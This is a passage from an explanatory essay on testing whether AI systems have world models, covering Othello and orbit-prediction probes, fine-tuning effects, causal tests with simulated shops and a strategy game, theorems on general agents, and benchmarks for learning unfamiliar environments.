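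The scores also depend on the number of labelled examples. In Othello, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36 with 10 examples. With 500 examples, its R-IB fell to 0.58 and its D-IB rose to 0.85. A network that has seen few examples may give most inputs the same output. A tester should therefore vary the number of examples and compare trained and untrained networks at each number.

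### Whether the scores predict success on other tasks

As a check on the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained all ten networks on three questions about the Othello board, such as which player has more discs. Training on next-token prediction helped every kind of network on all three questions, and it raised the transformer's accuracy on the disc question from 75 to 96 percent. This is a sign the transformer had learned something useful about the board, even though its probe scores were no better than the untrained version's.

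The researchers combined the two probe scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported that it correlated strongly with performance on these questions. They concluded that networks with better probe scores transfer better to new tasks. But they gave the correlations without their signs. Correlations calculated from the published scores for the ten networks match the reported figures for accuracy in size but are negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate.

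Much of this is due to one network, the untrained RNN. Its nearly random outputs gave it a D-IB of 0.99 and therefore a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeded 5. It was also among the least accurate networks. Without it, the strongest correlation falls from −0.96 to about −0.43. The probe may still measure something worthwhile, but these results don't show that a good score predicts success on other tasks.

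### Boards with the same legal moves

If a network's predictions on new tasks do not follow the exact board, the network may be grouping together boards that allow the same next moves, as Vafa and colleagues suggest. They tested this by fine-tuning networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but even the wrong ones frequently had the same legal moves as the true board.

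They also computed D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal next moves and pairs with different ones. For the transformer in Othello, D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the strip, it was 0.63 for pairs among the three middle cells and 0.71 for other pairs. The gap was statistically significant for every kind of network in both environments.

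This is evidence that the networks do not track every state equally well, but it does not show that they only detect the ends. A network that only detected the ends, and gave all the middle cells the same output, would have a D-IB of zero on those pairs, but the trained networks scored between 0.63 and 0.87.

The gap on the strip could also reflect the distance between cells. Two different middle cells are on average about 1.3 cells apart, while other pairs average about 2.3. A network that tracked position but tended to give neighbouring cells similar outputs would show the same kind of gap. Comparing cells 1 and 2 with cells 2 and 3 would help separate the two explanations, because both pairs are neighbours but only cells 2 and 3 allow the same moves. In Othello, boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways.

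Othello networks can represent much more than which moves are legal. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a simple probe on an earlier Othello network identified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with about 99 percent accuracy. A network may need this detail for later predictions, since a disc that doesn't affect the next move can matter several moves later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports this explanation. Networks given "myopic" training, which did not reward computing things in advance for later moves, represented the board much less. They also predicted moves less well, so the comparison is imperfect. A network might therefore represent the board in detail even though the legal moves have more influence on what it learns next.

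### The orbit experiment

Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had learned Newton's mechanics.

The researchers simulated 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens in all), each describing a star with up to ten planets. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known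 position.

#### Comparison with an oracle

Two planets almost never have exactly the same position and velocity, so the tester has to check whether similar states get similar outputs. How similar the outputs should be depends on the functions being learned. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the network with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state directly: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets in which the outputs were linear functions of this state, then trained both the network and the oracle on each one. For any two inputs x and x′, they measured agreement as

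agreement(x, x′) = − average of [prediction for x − prediction for x′]²,

taking the average over all the datasets. If the network extrapolated from the Newtonian state, its agreement on each pair would match the oracle's, and a graph of one against the other would be a 45-degree line. The actual graph was far from this line. The network often gave similar outputs to very different states and different outputs to similar ones.

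#### Predicting forces

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true force vectors for 1 percent of the points on our solar system's eight orbits. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

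In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated orbits and two labelled points from each of 1,000 test orbits. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

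and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. For the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that the network behaves as if it had constructed a different law for each sample of solar systems. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it failed to learn Newton's law. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one test set. If those predictions followed no simple formula, the search could have returned different formulas just by fitting chance patterns in each sample.

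The comparison also favoured the oracle, which received both masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the network could not infer the planet's mass from the positions. The two labelled points from each test orbit could help only if the network connected them with the rest of the orbit. However, the researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and gave it an easier version of the test. That network still did badly, and symbolic regression returned a force that depended on m₁ / eʳ.

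#### The test of language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the strength at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor.

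The prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes", without mentioning force. A model could have learned Newton's law and still not connected it to these numbers. The failure is therefore evidence about whether the models could identify the law as relevant without being told, but only weak evidence about whether they had a model of gravity. Developers have since released several newer generations of all three, so we can infer little about current models from this result.

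### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so at first it has no information about which bins are next to each other. Liu and colleagues tried to read each bin's true coordinate from the numbers learned by the network that Vafa's team had released, and got an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these numbers, it broke up into four fuzzy clumps.

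In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, they found that the quality of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins would therefore require about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network cannot calculate a force without the relevant distance. This can't be the whole explanation, since the network predicted positions very accurately and must have recovered much of the missing detail somewhere. But the bins could still make it hard for the network to learn from a few examples. If it has not learned that two bins are neighbours, an example of the force in one helps it little with the other.

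#### Changing how much of the orbit the network can see

Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, without bins. At first, small errors built up as the networks predicted step by step, and sometimes the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks more robust. With the best noise level, they predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

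The researchers also varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction. If no force acted, the planet would keep going in a straight line and cover the same distance in the next step. Gravity adds a correction:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network that can see only two positions therefore has to calculate something close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it could instead fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used probes to measure how accurately they could read the quantities needed for each method.

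| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The long-context networks also predicted distant future positions better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. A tester who chose between these networks on predictive accuracy alone would therefore pick the one with the less Newtonian representation.

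The short-context result is less surprising because the design left the network few alternatives to computing the force. The sun's mass was also the same in every orbit, so the network only had to learn how acceleration depends on position, not how the force depends on the masses.

#### No model, or a different one

Liu argues in a post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that "world models are not unique". People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and Liu thinks a network that continues ellipses has a world model too. But the summary of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the strategy of such networks as one that "does not reflect the true physical mechanism". These descriptions can both be right, because an ellipse-fitting network is like Andreas's orrery rather than the gravitational simulator.

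The original network's training data did not favor Newton's account over one that only continues an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse and both accounts made the same predictions. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where continuing an ellipse would not work.

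The oracle comparison may also have penalised a network for using different variables. If we know a planet's position, its velocity and the mass of its star, we can calculate its elliptical orbit and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa. The Newtonian and Keplerian descriptions therefore distinguish the same states, but a function that is linear in one set of variables may be complicated in the other. The oracle learned functions that were linear in Newton's variables. Those functions could be hard to learn for a network that represented orbits as ellipses, even if it tracked the complete state.

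The network's failure on the force vectors in our own solar system is harder to explain this way. The researchers scaled the forces separately for each planet, which removed the effect of the masses. The scaled force then depends only on the planet's current position relative to the Sun, and an ellipse-fitting network needs that position too. The bins seem a better explanation for this failure than the network having learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's.

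The original network plausibly had a Keplerian model, but Liu and colleagues did not show this directly. They found the ellipse parameters in new networks, which were trained without bins, on single planets, with one fixed time step. Finding these parameters in the original network with a probe would be more direct evidence, but it would still leave some doubt, since the ellipse and the force can each be calculated from the same positions and velocities. A better test would use cases where the two methods give different predictions. For example, if something pushed the planet into a new orbit, a network that used only the last two positions could adjust within two steps. A network that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would make errors for longer, because many of those positions would belong to the old orbit.

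### Whether fine-tuning reveals or destroys a model

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and explained the failure differently. They argue that the network had learned about forces but that fine-tuning destroyed what it had learned. To test this, they tried several ways of predicting forces on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

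| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The unchanged network contained much more readily usable information about force than the raw positions did, but most of this advantage disappeared after full fine-tuning. On orbits from our solar system, the fully fine-tuned network's predictions for Jupiter correlated at about −0.9 with the true force. The linear probe did well on most planets, but its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

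Internò and colleagues also looked for the information that fine-tuning had removed. In the parts of the network that changed most, the strongest correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. This is a partial loss of information, although the paper sometimes describes it as complete erasure. The researchers blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses.

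This criticism is reasonable for the solar-system experiment, since all eight planets orbit the same star, but less so for the experiment that produced the five false laws, where Vafa and colleagues used stars of varying mass. Part of the linear probe's advantage over fine-tuning in the table may also come from better examples rather than from leaving the network unchanged, because the probe learned from 10,000 examples taken from the varied data.

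Internò and colleagues recovered only an approximate law. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's predictions gave a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass, rather than the product of the masses divided by r². Being able to read the force from the network also does not prove that the network used it to predict orbits. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that a successful linear probe is compatible with quite different representations.

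Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that were trained to simulate exploding stars but predicted them badly. A linear probe on the unchanged networks estimated the explosion's energy poorly, with errors of about 140 percent. Full fine-tuning reduced the average error to about 18 percent, though the error varied widely between test sets. The networks probably learned to estimate energy during fine-tuning. Untrained copies, like those in the Othello experiment, help detect this because they show how much a network can learn from the new examples alone.

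#### A network with a good map that fails to use it

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides clearer evidence that a network can have a good map and still fail after fine-tuning. Park trained a small transformer on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network never received the cities' coordinates, but its internal activity formed a recognisable map of the world.

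Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on questions that included them. If the network placed the new cities on its existing map, learning about them from one kind of question should help with the others. Fine-tuning on questions about angles helped with all the other kinds. But after fine-tuning on questions about distance, the network could use the new cities only in that kind of question.

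Adding distance questions to another kind of question often gave worse results than using the other kind alone. The new cities' positions, as read from the network, had errors nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances. A network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the Atlantic location did not cause the errors. Park suggests that fine-tuning on distances stored the new cities in a part of the network's activity separate from the shared map.

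Park's networks were small, and the experiments do not explain why distances had this effect. But they show that a network's response to new examples depends on the task as well as on the model it already has. If Park had fine-tuned only on distances, the network would have seemed to have no map. A tester who uses the inductive bias probe should therefore try several kinds of output and, as Park did, mix some of the original training data into the fine-tuning to reduce forgetting. If the network still fails, the tester has good evidence that it does not readily use the claimed model to learn new tasks. To find out whether the network had the model before fine-tuning, the tester also has to examine the unchanged network.

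## Testing predictions about actions never seen in training

The orbit networks only had to predict how planets move when nothing interferes with them. Many other networks have to predict the results of actions, such as cutting a price or raising the dose of a drug. People usually had reasons for the actions recorded in the training data, and those reasons may be connected with the outcome. A network can then accurately predict what follows when people choose an action for their usual reasons, but be wrong about what would follow if the action were imposed regardless of the circumstances.

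### Discounts on hot days

Suppose a shop discounts ice cream only on hot days. It sells 200 ice creams on hot days and 100 on cold ones, and the discount has no effect on sales. A learner that associates discounts with high sales predicts that the shop would sell 200 with a discount on a cold day. A learner with a correct causal model predicts 100, because it represents the heat as the cause of the extra sales.

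The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation separates the two cases. P(sales | discount) describes sales on days when we observe a discount, and P(sales | do(discount)) describes sales when somebody imposes one. If half of all days are hot, the averages are

average sales with an observed discount = 200

average sales with an imposed discount = 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

The shop's records can't show which learner is right. The rules "sales are 100, plus 100 if there is a discount" and "sales are 100, plus 100 if it is hot" both fit every day perfectly, and both would also fit held-out days from the same shop.

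A correct prediction about a discount on a cold day is therefore good evidence of a causal model, but only because a learner of associations would get it wrong from the same records. If the shop had tossed a coin every morning to decide whether to offer a discount, its records would show that discounts made no difference, and both learners would predict 100. This is why a tester needs to know how people chose the actions in the training data.

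### Price cuts that merchants never tried

Nobody knows what a real shop would have sold under a price cut it never made. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (Iyer, 2026) therefore uses simulated shops, where a known formula gives the expected sales under any plan. In some simulations, merchants place promotions at random. In others, they favour weeks when they expect strong sales, much as the ice-cream shop did.

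Iyer trained models on 252 weeks of sales and had them forecast the next eight, both under the merchants' own plan and under eight plans that never appeared in training. Two of these deepened every price cut to 50 or 60 percent, when cuts in training had ranged from 10 to 40 percent. Four raised or lowered the regular price by 5 or 10 percent. One moved promotions to the quietest weeks, and one dropped them altogether. For each plan, the error was

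error = | log (predicted change in sales / true change in sales) |,

so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction that is wrong by a factor of two scores about 0.69.

The study compared 12 versions of a world model, 12 versions of LightGBM (a program that builds decision trees) and one log-linear regression, which fits a fixed formula. "World model" here means a separately trained network that compresses data from recent weeks into a state and simulates how that state would change under a given plan.

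#### Whether good forecasters did well on new plans

Across all 25 versions, those that forecast the merchants' own plans better also tended to do better on the new plans, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.66. This was mostly because some kinds of model were better than others at both. Among the versions of the world model alone, the correlation was 0.43 or 0.64 when merchants placed promotions at random, but it fell as low as −0.69 when merchants favoured strong weeks. In those simulations, the versions that forecast the merchants' own plans best tended to do worst on new ones. Iyer attributes this to their having learned most from the merchants' plans, and so having learned the wrong effect.

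The reversal was not consistent. When merchants tied their promotions even more closely to demand in the same kind of simulation, the correlation was −0.05. For the versions of LightGBM, the correlation never became negative. So forecast accuracy is an unreliable way to choose between versions of a world model, but it is not always misleading.

#### The same rules in simpler models

Extra training intended to teach the world model about actions made almost no difference, but giving it the regular price and building in three rules helped. The rules were that a deeper price cut can never reduce sales, that the extra sales from cutting further can level off, and that a lasting change in the regular price has a separate effect from a temporary cut. Iyer then gave the same information to the simpler models, adapting the rules to each. The entries below give the median error on new plans before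 and after these additions.

| Model | Sales follow the log-linear formula | Gain from deeper cuts levels off | Shape that none of the rules can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.06 → 0.39 | 1.39 → 0.27 | 0.92 → 0.30 |
| LightGBM | 0.93 → 0.82 | 0.89 → 0.59 | 0.72 → 0.49 |
| Log-linear regression | 0.82 → 0.13 | 1.22 → 0.17 | 0.76 → 0.40 |

A simple regression with the same rules did better than the world model Iyer tested, so the rules account for most of the world model's improvement from 1.39 to 0.27. Without that comparison, the improvement might have looked like evidence that the model had learned how prices work. The world model did better than the regression only when the true response had a shape that the rules did not allow for, and then it won in 36 of 40 simulations. It did about as well in those cases after Iyer removed the component that rolls the state forward, so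 its advantage did not come from simulating the shop week by week.

The average over eight plans combines two kinds of new action, which a tester should report separately. A promotion in a quiet week is new because of its circumstances, as in the ice-cream example, while a 60 percent cut is new because it is outside the range of the data. Iyer also added random promotions to 5 percent of the training data. These broke the link between promotions and demand, but their cuts were still no deeper than 40 percent, and the plain world model's error only fell from 1.39 to 1.37.

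A simulation of medical dosing shows the ice-cream problem more starkly. The drug always helped, but doctors gave higher doses to sicker patients. The plain world model predicted that a dose higher than any in training would harm patients about twice as much as it would really have helped them. With rules about dosing, the model correctly predicted a benefit, but it was only 6 percent of the true one.

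Iyer also used real sales records, keeping every price cut deeper than 30 percent out of the training data. In one data set, the rules reduced the world model's error on price cuts made without other promotion from 0.63 to 0.56 (on a different scale), but LightGBM's error was 0.53 without the rules. The merchants chose these cuts, so this tests rare actions rather than imposed ones.

### Interventions in a strategy game

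Testers can see what an action leads to in a computer game by saving the game, imposing the action and continuing from the same point. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CivWorldBench* with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, do research and fight. They continued each saved game with no edit, with a real edit such as a change to a civilization's treasury, and with a placebo edit that should make almost no difference.

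Language models read a history of the game and forecast quantities such as a civilization's score, with and without the edit. The difference between the two forecasts is the predicted effect. The researchers measured its accuracy with a score they call capture:

capture = 1 − Σ | predicted effect − true effect | / Σ | true effect |.

A model that always predicts no effect has a capture of 0. If an edit adds 10 points and a model predicts 25, its capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, even though it got the direction right. The table shows three of the eleven models tested. A forecasting score of 0 means the model did no better than extending the current trend, and a direction score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

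| | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

GLM-5.3 made the best ordinary forecasts of the eleven models, but was much worse than Opus 5 and Sol at predicting the direction of an effect. All the models had negative capture, so they would have done better by predicting that the edits changed nothing. The ceiling for capture is only 0.39 because chance events also make the continuations differ.

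The placebo edits help explain the poor scores. Most models changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real edit, which suggests they were responding more to the existence of an edit than to its content. Without the placebos, their better-than-chance accuracy in predicting the direction of change would have looked like stronger evidence of a causal model.

These failures do not show that the models cannot predict interventions. Sol's capture rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had tools and a manual with the game's rules and regularities from other games. It seems to have lacked knowledge of this particular world, which the researchers had modified, and it could use that knowledge when given it. Sol also did better when Li and colleagues had it write and run a simulator of the game before answering.

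### What success at many goals requires

Instead of testing an agent's predictions, some researchers ask whether it could have succeeded without a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its choices contain an approximate model of its environment.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules do not change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the complete state, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach cell 3, move right, and land in cell 4", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. δ therefore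 limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent.

The model consists of the transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, a tester can obtain an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices with

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals of up to 201 steps. If δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the truth. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is still within 0.16. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, because an agent with δ = 0.1 could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

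#### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose that moves on the five-cell strip sometimes fail, and that a move right from cell 3 works 70 percent of the time. The tester has the agent make an opening move and then attempt this move right ten times, returning to cell 3 after each attempt. The agent succeeds if it opens with "left" and at most k attempts work, or if it opens with "stay" and more than k work. Its opening move shows which outcome it predicts.

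| k | Chance that at most k attempts work | Chance that more than k work | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | stay |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | stay |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The tester raises k from 0 to 10 and notes when the agent switches. The best possible agent switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.4 might still open with "stay" at k = 7, because 38 percent is more than 0.6 times 62 percent. It would then switch at k = 8, and the estimate would be 0.8. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives an estimate of every transition probability.

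Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. None of the agents met the assumption about regret, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

#### Agents that look one step ahead

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If such an agent wants to reach cell 4 from cell 3, it should move right whether that works 70 percent of the time or 20 percent, provided no other move is better. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect one-step agent's choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent could have a model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. Predicting one token at a time is not enough to make this second result apply to language models, because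 they produce probabilities rather than a single choice of action.

According to Richens and colleagues, the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. This is much weaker than the claim the theorem is often cited to prove, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. In the theorem, the fixed response counts as the model even if it is the same in every state. On a strip where moves always work, an agent that always chooses "stay" keeps the token perfectly predictable, but nobody could learn anything about the strip from its choices.

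#### Changed conditions

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. Adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. For example, suppose the state includes the temperature of a room and the reading on a thermometer. An agent can plan using the probabilities of how this pair will change without knowing which of them causes the other. But if somebody starts warming the thermometer by hand, the agent needs to know that the reading doesn't affect the room's temperature.

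Even perfect transition probabilities leave some causal questions unanswered. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that an agent's success at these goals can be used to infer what would follow an imposed action, but not what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose moves left and moves right from cell 3 each work half the time. Both might fail whenever the floor is sticky, or each might work exactly when the other would fail. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. If a move right has just failed, only a fuller causal model can show whether a move left would have worked.

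### Whether a recoverable model counts

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The paper also appeared as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

The full set of goals is enormous, but the proof uses only a small part of it. On the strip there are 5 states, 3 actions, 5 possible next states and 11 values of k, so a lookup table with 5 × 3 × 5 × 11 = 825 opening moves would cover all the tester's questions about ten attempts. With this table and simple directions for getting back to the right cell, an agent could place every bet correctly. The tester would then recover the transition probabilities from an agent that had never represented them. As with Andreas's outside work,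 the tester's procedure would turn the answers into a model.

The assumption about success is also stronger than it sounds. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the complete state. Cifuentes notes that an agent can carry out the goals in the proof by moving at random after its opening move, so only the opening move requires reasoning. The goals are in effect questions about whether a probability is above or below some value, and an agent that answers enough of them correctly must contain the probabilities. The proof is valid, but it gives little reason to think that an agent merely good at ordinary tasks contains these probabilities, since it may never need to make such judgments.

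An agent with one fixed goal can reveal very little. If its move depends only on which cell the token is in, it has at most 3⁵ = 243 policies on the strip, so the exact transition probabilities cannot be worked out from the best one. Nayebi writes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

The extensions weaken some assumptions but have limitations of their own. Cifuentes needs δ to be less than one half, because otherwise an agent could qualify by tossing a coin for each opening move, which would reveal nothing. The result for agents with a limited view also defines goals in terms of the true state, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Nayebi requires only that regret be low on average, but part of the resulting error bound depends on regret alone, so longer goals cannot reduce the bound to zero.

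The theorem is therefore good evidence that a capable agent contains information about transitions, but weak evidence that it has built a model it can use to explain, imagine and plan. To help distinguish the two, the tester could make moving right from cell 3 work only 20 percent of the time and let the agent discover this while pursuing one goal. An agent with a single model should then change its bets on every other goal that involves the same move, while an agent with a table would have to relearn each entry. Editing the agent's internal activity would test more directly whether it uses a model. A tester could also wrongly conclude from poor performance that an agent has no model, since an agent may have a good model and plan badly with it.

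### Whether learning to predict helps agents act

If agents use what they learn about their world, training them to predict it more accurately should help them act. Developers have reported that language models act better after being rewarded for predicting what they will observe next. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan et al., 2026) tested whether the improvement came from the predictions being correct.

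Researchers trained copies of the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. One copy earned rewards for predicting the true next observation. Another earned rewards for matching a real observation from a different moment. For a third copy, a coin flip decided each reward. The table shows results for prompts that listed the available actions.

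| Training signal | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on true observations raised the single-attempt success rate by about 26 percentage points. Training on mismatched observations produced 89 percent of that gain, even though it made the model's predictions much worse than before. Training on coin flips produced 73 percent of the gain. When the prompt did not list the available actions, the copy trained on true observations succeeded in 9 percent of single attempts, compared with about 14 percent for each of the other two.

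Something other than better prediction must explain most of the improvement. Before the extra training, 63 percent of the model's steps produced no action that the environment could carry out. All three kinds of training reduced this to 20 percent or less. The trained copies also considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less. A developer who compared only the first two rows of the table could easily have attributed the whole gain to a better model of the household.

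The experiment used only one small and fairly old language model, and correct observations did give it a modest advantage when the prompt listed the actions. Che and colleagues also cite a Rubik's cube study in which training on the true states improved a network's representation of the cube, and networks with better representations gained more from later training. Learning to predict may therefore help agents in some settings, but an agent's improvement after such training is not by itself evidence that it acts on a better model.

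CivWorldBench includes a similar comparison, in which four language models advised a game-playing agent on its plans. Advice from Sol and Opus 5 raised the agent's score by more than a point on average, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it slightly, although Kimi K3 was the best at ordinary forecasting. The researchers suggest that useful advice depends more on inferring hidden facts and predicting interventions than on ordinary forecasting. That may be right, but Sol scored lower than Kimi K3 on interventions overall, and four advisers are too few to establish which ability mattered.

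## Testing how an unfamiliar environment is learned

Most of the networks described so far trained for a long time in the same environment where researchers tested them. People often need much less practice. Someone new to a video game can usually play it passably within minutes and switch to a different goal without starting again. If a system can do the same, that is evidence that it has a model, because a learner that only links situations to actions has to encounter each kind of situation many times.

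### The Frostbite challenge

Lake and colleagues proposed a test of this kind using Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and has to get inside it before time runs out. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues had trained a network called the Deep Q-Network (DQN) on the game. DQN learns to estimate how much each action will eventually add to the score.

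The DQN played for about 924 hours and scored less than 10 percent as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83 and 96 percent, but the first of these was at only 46 percent after 231 hours and was barely better than random play after two hours. Two of Lake's co-authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. These were single games, though, and one of the two had scored below that average a few minutes earlier.

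These results for networks are out of date, since language models can now learn some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. The comparison was also uneven, because people came to Frostbite knowing about objects, cold water and video games, while the DQN started with random weights. The gap in speed therefore reflects differences in prior knowledge as well as in how people and the DQN learned.

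Lake and colleagues suggested altered goals that make a better test, including getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, finishing each level at the last moment, and touching every ice floe exactly once. A player with a model of the game can use it for all of these. Lake and colleagues expected the DQN to fail without retraining because it estimates only one score, though they did not run the experiment. Some altered goals are better than others at showing whether a player has a model. A learner with stored visits, like the one in the revaluation experiments, could adjust if fish became more valuable. It would have more trouble touching every floe exactly once, because the best next jump then depends on which floes the player has already touched.

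### Exploring first and answering questions later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general procedure called WorldTest. The system first explores an environment without reward, much like the rats in the latent learning experiment. It can reset the environment to its starting state any number of times. The tester tells it what type of test will follow, but not the details. After the system ends its exploration, the tester sets a task whose answer depends on how the whole environment works, not just on what the system saw.

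Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, such as board games and simulations of growing plants. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- **Predicting what is hidden.** The system watches a recording with parts of the grid covered, then chooses which of six pictures shows the covered part of the last frame.
- **Detecting a changed rule.** One rule changes partway through, and the system has to report when. A late answer earns partial credit, while an answer more than one step early earns nothing.
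- **Planning.** The system has to produce a given arrangement in part of the grid, without using the reset.

Habits formed by reward would not help with these tasks, because exploration earned no reward. The second task is especially useful because a system can notice a broken rule only if it had some expectation about that rule.

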